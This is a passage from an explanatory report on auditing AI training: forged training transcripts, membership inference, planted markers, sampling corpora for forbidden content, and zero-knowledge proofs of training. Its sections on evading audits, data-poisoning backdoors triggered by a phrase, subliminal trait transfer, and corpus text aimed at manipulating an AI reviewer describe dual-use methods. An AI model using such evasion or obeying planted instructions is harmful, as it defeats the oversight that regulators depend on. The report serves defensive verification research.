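The left side counts the values the forger can change, and the right side counts the conditions those changes must meet. Of these conditions, hb keep the hidden units' inputs the same and hd keep the first layer's gradient the same. For 32 MNIST images of 784 pixels and a layer of eight units, the forger has 25,088 values to change and 6,528 conditions to meet. With more than 30 units, the inequality fails, so the proof doesn't apply to a wide network trained on small batches.

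The forger also needs the altered records to be valid. Pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the solutions that Suliman and colleagues constructed are not guaranteed to meet this requirement, and a Verifier who checks the values could reject any that do not. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that finding valid solutions is computationally infeasible. Their theory does not cover the transformers used for language models.

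Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, studied how rare approximate substitutes are. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the volume of the set of records whose gradient is within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where r depends on the model and is smaller than d. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes this set about 10 billion times smaller. They conclude that a forger would need very unusual records, which statistical tests on the declared batches could flag.

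This is reassuring about substitutes that a forger might find by chance, but real datasets contain near-duplicates, which look ordinary and have nearly the same gradient. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, a seed computed from the data prevents the forger from choosing batches. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does the same by adding public randomness to cryptographic proofs. Wang and colleagues note that such randomness does not solve the problem of near-duplicates.

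### Testing the model from outside

An outsider who does not trust the transcript can test the model itself using membership inference, which relies on the same memorisation effect as Choi and colleagues' tests. The simplest membership inference tests measure only how well the model predicts a given text. Stronger ones also measure how well reference models that were not trained on the text predict it, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

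Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known membership inference tests with far more computing power than a normal auditor would have. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models for each test. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test gives a random training record a higher score than a random outside record, so guessing gives 0.5. With a normal amount of data and one pass through it, AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size. It rose to about 0.8 for one model after ten passes. Many verdicts on individual records were close to arbitrary and could change with the random seed.

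Banaei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, using the documents they had inserted into the OLMo stage. Tests without a reference model had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57. Even with an almost perfect reference model, the main test had an AUC of 0.77. If one document in 500 were in the training data, more than 99% of the documents that test flagged would be false alarms.

Repetition makes detection much easier. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs. After the later stages of training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect of one insertion remained.

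A developer who expects such a test can rewrite the text before training on it. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) had AI models paraphrase five collections of text, then fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on the results. With low-rank adaptation, the best test detected 12–20% of the original records at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 3–8% of the paraphrased ones. The model answered questions about the material as well as before. When the whole model was fine-tuned, the tests stayed well above chance, but their scores shifted enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable.

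Courts have not had to rely on such tests so far. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US copyright case about books used for training, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions.

### Why the false-positive rate is hard to establish

Before using a test to accuse a developer, an auditor needs to know its false positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors cannot determine this rate for commercial models using ordinary records. They would have to know how the same model would behave without the disputed record, which would require the rest of the training data, the exact training procedure and enough compute to train the model again.

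Researchers have often compared the disputed text with texts that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training data was collected. These texts also differ in other ways, including the events they mention, which can mislead the test. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, neither of which they had inserted into the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers and had improved on arXiv papers in general.

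Authors could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publication affects what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data included Wikipedia pages about him.

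### Planted markers and random choices

The problem disappears if the owner adds something random to the text before publishing it. For example, a newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page. After the model's release, the newspaper measures how well the model predicts the real number and ranks it among the possible alternatives. If the model was not trained on the number, the real one is equally likely to have any rank. With N possible numbers, the probability that it ranks among the top k by chance is therefore at most

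k / N.

If the real number is among the top 100 of 10,000, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The auditor does not need a reference model or any knowledge of the training data. But the owner must choose the number uniformly at random, and nobody may quote it elsewhere. The test also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many commercial services do not provide.

Owners can also randomise the wording of their documents. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner uses a language model to write several versions of each document, each with a different hidden statistical pattern, or watermark. The owner publishes one version, keeps the others private, and tests whether the model being checked predicts the published versions better than the private ones. The method detected test questions that appeared only once in the training data of a model with a billion weights, even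 though each set of questions made up less than 0.001% of that data.

*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a watermark that an auditor can detect from a model's answers alone. Its experiments covered models fine-tuned on the watermarked data. The signal is weaker when answers are short or predictable.

A valid marker test also makes a forged transcript less useful. Suppose a marker is missing from the transcript, but the model ranks it first among 10,000 alternatives. Either this is a coincidence with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, or the model learned the marker from data that the transcript leaves out. That would justify asking the developer for more evidence, even if every step passes a re-run.

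### Who can use these tests, and what a negative result shows

Only someone who controls a text before the developer collects it can plant a marker in it. Publishers and the creators of test questions can do this for future releases. The operators of a pathogen sequence database could also mark the copies they give out. But a regulator cannot add markers to text already online or to data that a developer produced itself.

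The developer could also make the random choice of which documents to include. *Hubble* (2025) inserted texts at random into the training data of a set of models for studying memorisation, so that researchers could measure how well membership tests work. This is useful for calibrating a test on an honest developer's model, but a dishonest developer would leave the forbidden documents out of the random selection.

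A Prover who knows about markers can try to remove them. Cleaning web pages may delete hidden text, and paraphrasing can weaken watermarks. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes markers that influence which topics a model brings up. These markers should survive paraphrasing better, but the paper's estimates of how detectable each type of marker is come from earlier research.

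A negative result from membership inference is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use a document at all, though it can count against heavy use. Suppose a Verifier initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a document was in the training data. A negative result for a document inserted once lowers that probability only to 49.3%, given the 3.8% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate in the main test by Banaei and colleagues. For an arXiv paper that would have appeared eight times, a negative result lowers it to about 18%. These figures assume that the developer did not rewrite the document first.

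## Searching a training corpus for forbidden content

The tests described so far cannot fully rule out training on undeclared data. Even if a Verifier is satisfied that a developer trained its model only on the declared dataset, it still has to check whether that dataset complies with the rules. The corpus for a large language model can contain a billion documents, and the forbidden ones may be few and hard to recognise.

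### How many documents to read

Nuclear inspectors have a formula for this kind of search. They cannot measure every container of uranium in a fuel plant, so they measure a random sample and look for containers whose contents do not match the operator's records. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (1982), gives the sample size in its *Safeguards Technical Manual* as

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

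where N is the number of items, d is the number of falsified items, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. For a training corpus, the items are documents and d is the number of tainted ones.

If the Verifier reads n of the N documents, each tainted document has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying unread. The chance that all d of them stay unread is roughly (1 − n/N)^d, and setting this equal to β gives the formula, which slightly overestimates how many documents the Verifier needs to read. When the sample is a small part of the corpus, the formula gives the same result as the earlier rule of 2.3/q draws, but it also works when the Verifier has to read most of the corpus.

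For a corpus of a billion documents and a 10% chance of missing everything, the formula gives these figures:

| Tainted documents | Documents to read | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 230,000 | 0.02% |
| 250 | 9.2 million | 0.9% |
| 10 | 206 million | 21% |
| 1 | 900 million | 90% |

Someone who spends a minute on each document can read about 100,000 a year. Finding one of 250 tainted documents would take about 90 people working for a year, or 9,000 people if only one document were tainted. The work also grows with the corpus. If the same 250 documents were among ten billion, the Verifier would have to read 92 million documents.

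### Why nuclear inspectors know what to look for

Nuclear inspectors calculate the number of falsified items as d = M/x, where M is the amount of missing material they want to be able to detect and x is the average amount in each item. The manual assumes that an evader will falsify as few items as possible and therefore empty each one completely. In one of its examples, a plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kg. An evader would have to empty 75 containers, so the inspectors need to check 470 for a 95% chance of finding at least one empty container.

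The amount M comes from weapons physics. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The required detection probability also depends on the material. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training guide, gives it as 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and 50% for low-enriched uranium. In the guide's example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies of low-enriched uranium, and an evader would have to replace 15 of them with dummies to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore need to measure only five assemblies to reach the 50% detection probability.

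Data auditors have no such minimum. A compute threshold defines the smallest violation, but a rule against a type of content usually forbids any amount of it, so d could be 1. Nobody can calculate from first principles how much pathogen data would make a model dangerous. That amount probably depends on the model, the training method and the rest of the corpus, and it could fall as methods improve. The closest substitute for a significant quantity is experimental evidence on how few documents can change a model's behaviour.

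### The 250-document result

The best-known evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. To the training text they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

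The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents, not their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned fine-tuning data and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

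A larger corpus therefore makes the tainted documents harder for a Verifier to find without making the backdoor harder to insert. But 250 documents is not the minimum for every kind of violation. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not examine whether the backdoors would survive the later stages of training. They also found that further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor.

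In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour through all the stages of training. They poisoned the first stage, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion weights ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of test prompts. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, the figure was 20%. Both results come from single training runs. With the larger number of poisoned documents, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

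If a violation needs 2,500 documents, a Verifier has to read about 920,000 documents from a corpus of a billion, a tenth as many as if the violation needed only 250. A Verifier who relies on such a minimum is assuming that nobody will find a way to commit the same violation with fewer documents.

Some kinds of harm depend on the share of bad data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how poisoned text worsens a model's predictions on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. To cause the same damage in a larger corpus, a Prover would have to add proportionally more bad text, so the Verifier's sample could stay the same size.

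### Rules that limit a share

A rule can also be about a share of the data, as in Scher's example of a 5% cap on code. To check this, the Verifier draws random tokens from the corpus and notes whether each one belongs to code. Estimating a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

draws. For a share of 5% and a margin of half a percentage point, this comes to about 7,300 draws. As in the earlier sampling rule, the size of the corpus does not matter. At one draw a minute, one person could finish in about three weeks.

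Large violations take even less work to detect. About 220 draws would catch a Prover whose corpus is 10% code nine times out of ten, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a Prover who is exactly at the limit. Catching a Prover whose corpus is 5.5% code equally reliably would take about 17,000 draws, but such a small excess matters much less. The Prover's best option may be to dispute what counts as code, for example in a tutorial that mixes programs with explanations. The parties to an agreement would have to settle on a definition in advance.

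The wording of a rule therefore largely determines how much work it takes to audit. Checking a 5% cap takes one person three weeks, while checking a total ban could occupy thousands of people for a year. Regulators could reduce the work by replacing a ban with a very low limit. If the rule allowed fewer than one forbidden document in a million, the Verifier would need to read about 2.3 million documents, regardless of the corpus's size, to have a 90% chance of finding a forbidden one in a corpus at that limit.

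A low limit would also be fairer to honest developers. Under the nuclear formula, a single falsified item counts as detection, but a corpus collected from the web will probably contain some forbidden documents however carefully the developer filters it. If one document in a million gets past the filter, a sample of 9.2 million will contain about nine. If a dishonest developer added another 250 forbidden documents to the corpus, the sample would contain about 11, and the Verifier could not tell the two cases apart.

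### Missed documents and false alarms

These figures assume that the Verifier recognises every forbidden document it reads. If it recognises only a share s of them, the sample has to be larger:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)) / s.

If the Verifier recognises half as large a share of the tainted documents, it must read about twice as much of the corpus. With 250 tainted documents, the sample grows from 9.2 million documents to 18.3 million. If there are very few tainted documents, no sample is large enough to find one reliably. For example, if the corpus contains only one, a detector that recognises half of all tainted documents has a 50% chance of finding it, even after reading the entire corpus. The formula also assumes that each miss is independent of the others. A Prover who disguises every tainted document in the same way may get all of them past the detector.

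If a detector wrongly flags one document in 10,000, people must review about 920 false alarms in a sample of 9.2 million documents. If the corpus contains 250 tainted documents, the sample includes only two or three of them on average, so about one flagged document in 400 is a real violation.

An automated detector can read the whole corpus instead of a sample. If the detector is a language model with a billion weights, it needs about 2 billion FLOP to read a token. At 1,000 tokens per document, reading a billion documents takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 58 days on one H100 at 40% utilisation. That is 0.02% of the compute in a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At the same false-alarm rate, the full search would wrongly flag 100,000 documents, which one person could review in about a year.

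A full search is therefore practical for content that a small model can recognise, and the model's errors matter more than the amount of text it has to read. The sampling formula still applies when an expert or a very large model has to judge each document, for example to decide whether a biology text contains dangerous knowledge.

Nuclear inspectors combine cheap and expensive checks. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* shows how to combine any number of measurement methods, with different accuracies and costs, and still guarantee a chosen detection probability. In an example from Geist, a store has 200 items with 5 kg of material each. For a 50% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, inspectors make six quick checks for empty items, three measurements for partly emptied ones and one precise laboratory analysis.

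The more precise measurements are needed because an evader may take a little from many items instead of emptying a few. Similarly, a developer could cut a forbidden text into ten pieces and put each in a different ordinary document. A sample is then more likely to include a tainted document, because there are ten times as many, but each is harder to recognise. A Verifier could respond by searching the whole corpus with a small model, having a larger model read a sample closely, and giving a few documents to experts.

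### How a Prover responds to a known audit rate

Game theorists study such contests as inspection games, in which the inspector and the evader each choose a strategy while taking the other's into account. The IAEA manual describes a simple version in which the evader chooses which items to falsify to maximize the chance of escaping detection, and the inspector chooses sample sizes, within a budget, to make that maximum as small as possible.

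Verification usually relies on random samples, as Avenhaus and Canty note. As with training segments, if the Prover could predict which documents the Verifier would read, it could hide the violation in the others. If the Verifier reads a random 1% of the documents, each one has a 1% chance of being read, wherever the Prover puts it.

The Prover does not gain by spreading the tainted documents over several sources either. Suppose it puts 100 among web pages, 100 among code files and 50 among scientific papers, and the Verifier reads 0.92% of each source. The Verifier's chances of missing every tainted document in each source are 40%, 40% and 63% respectively, but its chance of missing all 250 is the product of these, which is still 10%. The manual gives an example of a nuclear plant with seven groups of items, comparing three ways of taking 1,500 kg of uranium from different groups. The evader's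 chance of escaping detection is between 4.3% and 4.9% in each case.

A Prover who knows the audit rate does best to use fewer tainted documents. If the Verifier reads 0.92% of the corpus, it has a 90% chance of catching a Prover who uses 250 tainted documents but only a 21% chance of catching one who uses 25. Training on each of the 25 ten times might achieve the same effect as using 250. The Verifier therefore has to base its audit rate on the smallest number of documents that could serve the Prover's purpose.

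A Verifier who cannot afford to read enough can rely partly on penalties. By the earlier deterrence condition, with gain G and loss L, cheating does not pay once the chance of escaping is at most L/(G + L). Putting this in place of β in the safeguards formula gives the amount of reading needed for deterrence:

n = N(1 − [L/(G + L)]^(1/d)).

| Penalty compared with the gain | Highest chance of escape that still deters | Reading for 250 tainted documents | Reading for one tainted document |
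|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 9.2 million | 900 million |
| Equal | 50% | 2.8 million | 500 million |
| 9 times | 90% | 420,000 | 100 million |
| 99 times | 99% | 40,000 | 10 million |

If 250 documents are tainted, a penalty nine times the gain from cheating reduces the number of documents the Verifier must read from 9.2 million to 420,000. But this works only if the Prover can lose that much. For a model worth billions of dollars, a penalty 99 times the gain may be more than the company is worth, in which case the Verifier has to read more.

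Very large penalties also require strong proof that the developer broke the rule deliberately, because a few forbidden documents may have entered the corpus from the web by accident. A Verifier who relies on deterrence will also miss most of the violations that still happen. In the third row of the table, a Prover who ignores the penalty escapes detection nine times out of ten.

### Forbidden content that looks innocent

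A Prover who expects a search can disguise the forbidden documents. Baker and colleagues mention that a Prover could obscure biological sequence data to hide what a model is learning. The Prover would probably also have to teach the model to read the disguised text, which could leave further traces in the corpus.

A simpler way to hide forbidden content is to paraphrase it. A search for passages from known forbidden documents will miss the paraphrased version, but a model can still learn the same facts from it. A Prover could also train one model on forbidden material and have it write textbook explanations or practice questions to train another. This synthetic text might share no sentences with the original documents. Developers already use large amounts of synthetic text for legitimate reasons, so its presence is not suspicious.

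Reading for meaning would still catch a good paraphrase, but it may miss data that passes on a trait without mentioning it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reports such an effect. The researchers instructed a language model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies passed from one model to another in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

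The effect depends on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, and it mostly disappeared when they came from different families. A developer can easily meet this condition because it controls both models. Cloud and colleagues also had language models examine the data for the hidden traits, but this did not detect them reliably.

A dataset of such numbers would comply with a ban on any type of content, since it contains only numbers. However, the experiments transferred preferences and general tendencies, which is very different from transferring detailed knowledge of a pathogen. Subliminal learning is therefore more of a problem for a Verifier checking rules about how a model should behave than for one checking rules about what it should know.

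### Checking for disguised data

Baker and colleagues propose four checks on training data, and each has weaknesses.

In the first method, which comes from codebreaking, the Verifier measures how often different tokens occur and compares the result with what is normal for that type of data. Encoded text is likely to stand out, but so are rare languages, tables and new kinds of synthetic data. The Verifier also has to test each document separately, because a few documents can be too small a share of the corpus to change its overall statistics. The 250 poisoned documents in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model contained about 420,000 of its 260 billion tokens.

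The Verifier can also measure how well an existing language model predicts each document. A document that the model predicts badly is unlike the text it was trained on. This test would probably expose the documents that Souly and colleagues used, because they contained long stretches of random tokens. It is much less promising against the poisoned documents of Hu and colleagues, many of which read like ordinary technical writing. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would need to catch nearly all of the poisoned documents, because so few are needed to poison a model.

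The Verifier can also check where the data came from. For a random sample of documents, the Prover shows where each one appears in a public dataset, names the company that supplied it, or provides the program that generated it. If 99% of a billion documents match a public dataset that someone has already searched thoroughly, only 10 million remain to be searched. Finding one of 250 tainted documents among those then means reading about 92,000 documents instead of 9.2 million. The Verifier can confirm every match by comparing hashes, so this step does not need a sample.

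But a document with a genuine origin can still be harmful. Baker and colleagues point out that the creator of a public dataset, or of a web page that ends up in one, could have hidden a message in it. The Verifier could accept only datasets that are several years old, so that a Prover would have to plan the violation far in advance. However, models trained on old data would be less useful. Suppliers might also collude with the Prover, although a large scheme would involve many people who could report it.

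Tracing synthetic data to its source is the most promising check against subliminal learning, because the warning sign is which model wrote the data rather than its content. The Verifier could demand the program and the model that produced a synthetic dataset, and examine that model for forbidden training or behaviour. It might also require developers to generate such data with a model from a different family from the one being trained, since the effect rarely crossed between families in the experiments. But this requirement would rule out many ordinary uses of synthetic data, and a model from another family could still write forbidden content openly.

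Finally, a capable AI model can read the documents and judge whether they comply. This method handles paraphrase best of the four, because the model can respond to a text's meaning. Scher, discussing AI review of code, notes that the reviewing model must be competent, resist manipulation and not sabotage the verification. Text in a training corpus could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. The Verifier also needs assurance that the right review was carried out every time. A Prover with access to the reviewing model could try different ways of disguising forbidden content until one passed, so the Verifier should keep the model and its instructions secret.

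None of these checks has a known detection rate against a Prover who is trying to evade it, so a Verifier cannot yet put a reliable value for s into the sampling formula. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data securely so that Verifiers can examine it again when detection methods improve. A Prover who disguises data today would then risk discovery for years, even if the current checks are weak.

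## Cryptographic proofs that a model was trained as stated

A Verifier who re-runs training needs the developer's data and weights, and can miss a single false segment by re-running only a sample. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid both problems. The developer commits to a dataset and to the finished weights, then generates a proof that a stated training algorithm produced those weights from that dataset. The Verifier can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights, and the proof covers every training step.

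*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined this kind of proof. An honest Prover's proof must pass, and a false statement may pass only with negligible probability, a property cryptographers call soundness. The Verifier must learn nothing except that the statement is true. Most designers also want the proof to take far less work to check than the training took.

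### Proving one training step

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved single steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which only small added matrices change. For each step, the Prover does the following:

1. It converts every number to a whole number and keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, because the proof requires exact arithmetic.
2. It commits to the weights, the training example and the intermediate values of the calculation.
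3. It proves that the model's predictions follow from the weights and the example.
4. It proves that the gradients follow from the predictions and the correct answer.
5. It proves that the new values of the small matrices follow from the gradients and the learning rate.

Most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which every result is a sum of products. The Prover uses a method called sumcheck to prove such sums. In each round, the Prover sends a short polynomial describing the partial sums, and the Verifier replies with a random number. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of 4,096 (2^12) terms takes 12 rounds. After the last round, only a claim about a few values remains, and the Prover has to show that these values match its commitments.

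Some functions, such as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities, are hard to express as sums and products. For these, both sides use a public table of valid input-output pairs, and the Prover proves that every pair it used is in the table. Liao and colleagues used tables with 65,536 entries.

The Prover calculates the random numbers itself by hashing all the commitments and messages so far, so the Verifier does not have to be present to send them. The Prover cannot know the numbers before it commits, because they depend on its commitments. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

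### Why a single false number fails

Sumcheck detects small errors because the Prover has to encode each matrix as a polynomial, which gives the matrix's own entries at certain inputs and other values everywhere else. If two matrices differ in one entry, their polynomials differ at almost every input. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns (2^24 entries) and a prime of about 2^254, the chance that they agree at a random input is at most

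24 / 2^254 ≈ 8 × 10^−76.

For a whole training step, Liao and colleagues give this limit on the probability that a false result passes:

m·d / |F| + C / |F| + ε

Here m is the number of sumcheck rounds, d is the highest power of any variable in the polynomials, |F| is the size of the prime, and C is the number of values looked up in tables. With a billion lookups, the second term is about 3 × 10^−68. The last term, ε, is the chance that the Prover can make a commitment match a false value. That would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers consider infeasible at this size. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates about 127 bits of security for a similar construction, or roughly one chance in 10^38.

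The Verifier therefore does not need to choose which steps to check. Even in a run of a million steps, the chance that any false step passes is below 10^−31. Exact arithmetic also removes the hardware noise that forced Verifiers to accept small differences.

These probabilities assume that the software proves the intended statement. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found that this assumption failed in a public version of zkLLM, a related system for proving a language model's outputs. They altered the model's weights and the proof still passed, because the code did not tie the weights to the statement. A regulator would need experts to review the proof software before relying on it.

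### Joining the steps and enforcing quotas

The developer also has to combine the proofs for individual steps into a proof for the whole run. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combined proofs for different layers and training steps without having to follow the order of training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which lets the developer keep adding training updates to the proof without fixing their number in advance.

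*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, October 2025) added rules about the data. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the starting model, the dataset and a manifest, which lists the data sources, licences, training settings and quotas. The dataset's fingerprint is the top hash of a Merkle tree. Each hash at the bottom of the tree covers one example with its source, licence and the version of the code that prepared it. To prove that an example belongs to a dataset of 200,000 examples, the developer needs about 18 further hashes.

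For every update, the developer proves that the batch came from this dataset and that the calculation used the settings in the manifest. The proof also contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. Each update's starting fingerprint must match the previous update's final one, so the developer cannot skip or reorder steps. The software then merges the proofs in pairs, with each merge producing a new proof that both were valid, until only one remains. Merging 10,000 proofs took 8.7 minutes on four chips. The final proof for a run was 4.1 MB, and a laptop could check it in 0.18 seconds.

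The quotas limit how many examples of each category the developer may use in an epoch:

Σₜ M·eₜ ≤ γ

The list eₜ marks the examples used in step t, the table M assigns every example to its categories, and γ contains the limits for those categories. In the experiments, the limits included 600 medical and 900 financial examples, so a developer who used 601 medical examples could not produce a valid proof. The Verifier learns that the limits hold but not which examples the developer chose. When Akgül and colleagues secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed.

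An adaptive Prover may still be able to manipulate training. It can derive the batches from a public seed, which lets the Verifier recompute them, or keep the seed secret and prove only that the examples belong to the dataset. With a secret seed, it could try many orders of the data and keep the one it prefers. The scheme also replaces some functions with approximations and accepts small errors in each update, within set limits. Akgül and colleagues report that attempts to exploit these inaccuracies failed because the limits apply to every step, but errors within the limits could still add up over 10,000 steps.

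The scheme proves every step when one developer does all the training, but only a sample of steps in federated training, where many participants update a shared model using their own data. With 200 simulated participants, checking 5% of their steps detected forbidden examples more than 97% of the time within two rounds. That figure can only apply to repeated violations, because if each step has a 5% chance of being checked, a participant has to cheat in about 69 steps before the chance of detection reaches 97%. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced proofs of training designed specifically for the federated setting.

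### What the proofs cost

The table also includes ZKAudit (2024), which proves training updates and lets an auditor query properties such as fairness, and Confidential-DPproof (2024), which proves that training added the noise required to protect individual records. The figures in the first four rows come from Liang and colleagues' comparison.

| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
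|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | Whole run | 10 minutes, plus 62 for commitments | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | Whole run on features from CIFAR-10 | 100 hours | None, because the auditor takes part throughout | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One update | 5.5 minutes | 9 kB | 0.006 seconds |
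| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | One update | 15 minutes, plus 4 for commitments | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion weights | One LoRA update on one example | 4 minutes, plus 9 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not stated | One LoRA update with texts of 2,048 tokens | 17–31 seconds | 0.2 MB | 0.008 seconds |

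The last row is hard to compare with the others because Akgül and colleagues do not name their model or give its size. At 17 seconds per update, proving 10,000 updates one after another would take about two days. The approximations also raised the finished model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2–3%.

Xia and colleagues re-ran Liao and colleagues' software on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Proving one update of a model with 13 billion weights on a text of 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds, and checking the proof took 47 seconds. The proving run did not fit on a chip with 40 GB of memory. Proving separate updates for 200,000 such texts would take one chip about two years.

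Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, whereas these proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, which together take up much more space than the model. For one update of a model with 7 billion weights, the software allocated 2.9 TB of memory in total, although it never needed all of it at once. Secure chips that sign a record of their work require much less computation, but the Verifier has to trust the manufacturer.

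### How far this is from a frontier run

As of late 2026, the largest language model for which anyone had proved a training step had 13 billion weights, and that step changed only the small LoRA matrices. For training that updates all the weights, published systems had reached networks with tens of millions of weights.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 31 times as many weights as the largest model in the table and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A LoRA update needs about four operations per weight per token, so the update that Xia and colleagues proved took about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP. The Llama run took 360 billion times as many. If proving time grew in proportion to the arithmetic, proving the whole run would take 3.7 million years on one A100. Training would take about 9,600 years on the same chip at 40% utilisation, so the proof would need roughly 380 times as much computing.

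This estimate is probably too low, because a frontier run changes every weight at every step and the Prover would have to commit to all of them each time. Baker and colleagues put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation needed for training. Xia and colleagues report a slowdown of about 11,000 times for LoRA on a model with 7 billion weights. However, that figure implies that the update took 0.023 seconds without a proof, which is less than the roughly 0.18 seconds an A100 at full speed would need for the arithmetic.

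In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed reducing the computation needed for proofs by proving only a sample of training steps, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They also object that existing systems verify a whole-number version of training rather than the calculation the chips performed. In their design, the developer commits to the data, starting weights and model structure, then to selected intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network record the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent commitments for a run that never took place. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer re-runs them and proves that the results match the commitments.

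Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run and that a prototype would take about three years to develop. But if one step out of a million is false, an auditor who demands proofs for 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of picking it. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token.

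### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training confirms that the developer used the committed data but not that the data's labels are correct. In the fine-tuning scheme, each hash covers the source and licence that the developer declared. A developer could label a virology paper as general text, count it towards the general quota and still obtain a valid proof. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), tools called oracles can guarantee that a program fetched a text from a particular website but cannot ensure that the text is correct. Someone still has to read the data or trust whoever supplied it.

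A proof of fine-tuning also doesn't show how the starting model was trained. A developer could train a model on pathogen data, publish its fingerprint as the starting point, and then prove that the fine-tuning used only harmless text. The proof would be valid, but the finished model might still retain pathogen information from the earlier training. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue, nothing after pretraining can be verified unless the pretraining can be verified too.

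The developer could also secretly do a second training run and prove only the first. To find the second run, the Verifier needs a way to account for the developer's chips. It also needs evidence that customers are using the proved model rather than the secret one. Proofs of inference could provide this, but zkLLM takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights.

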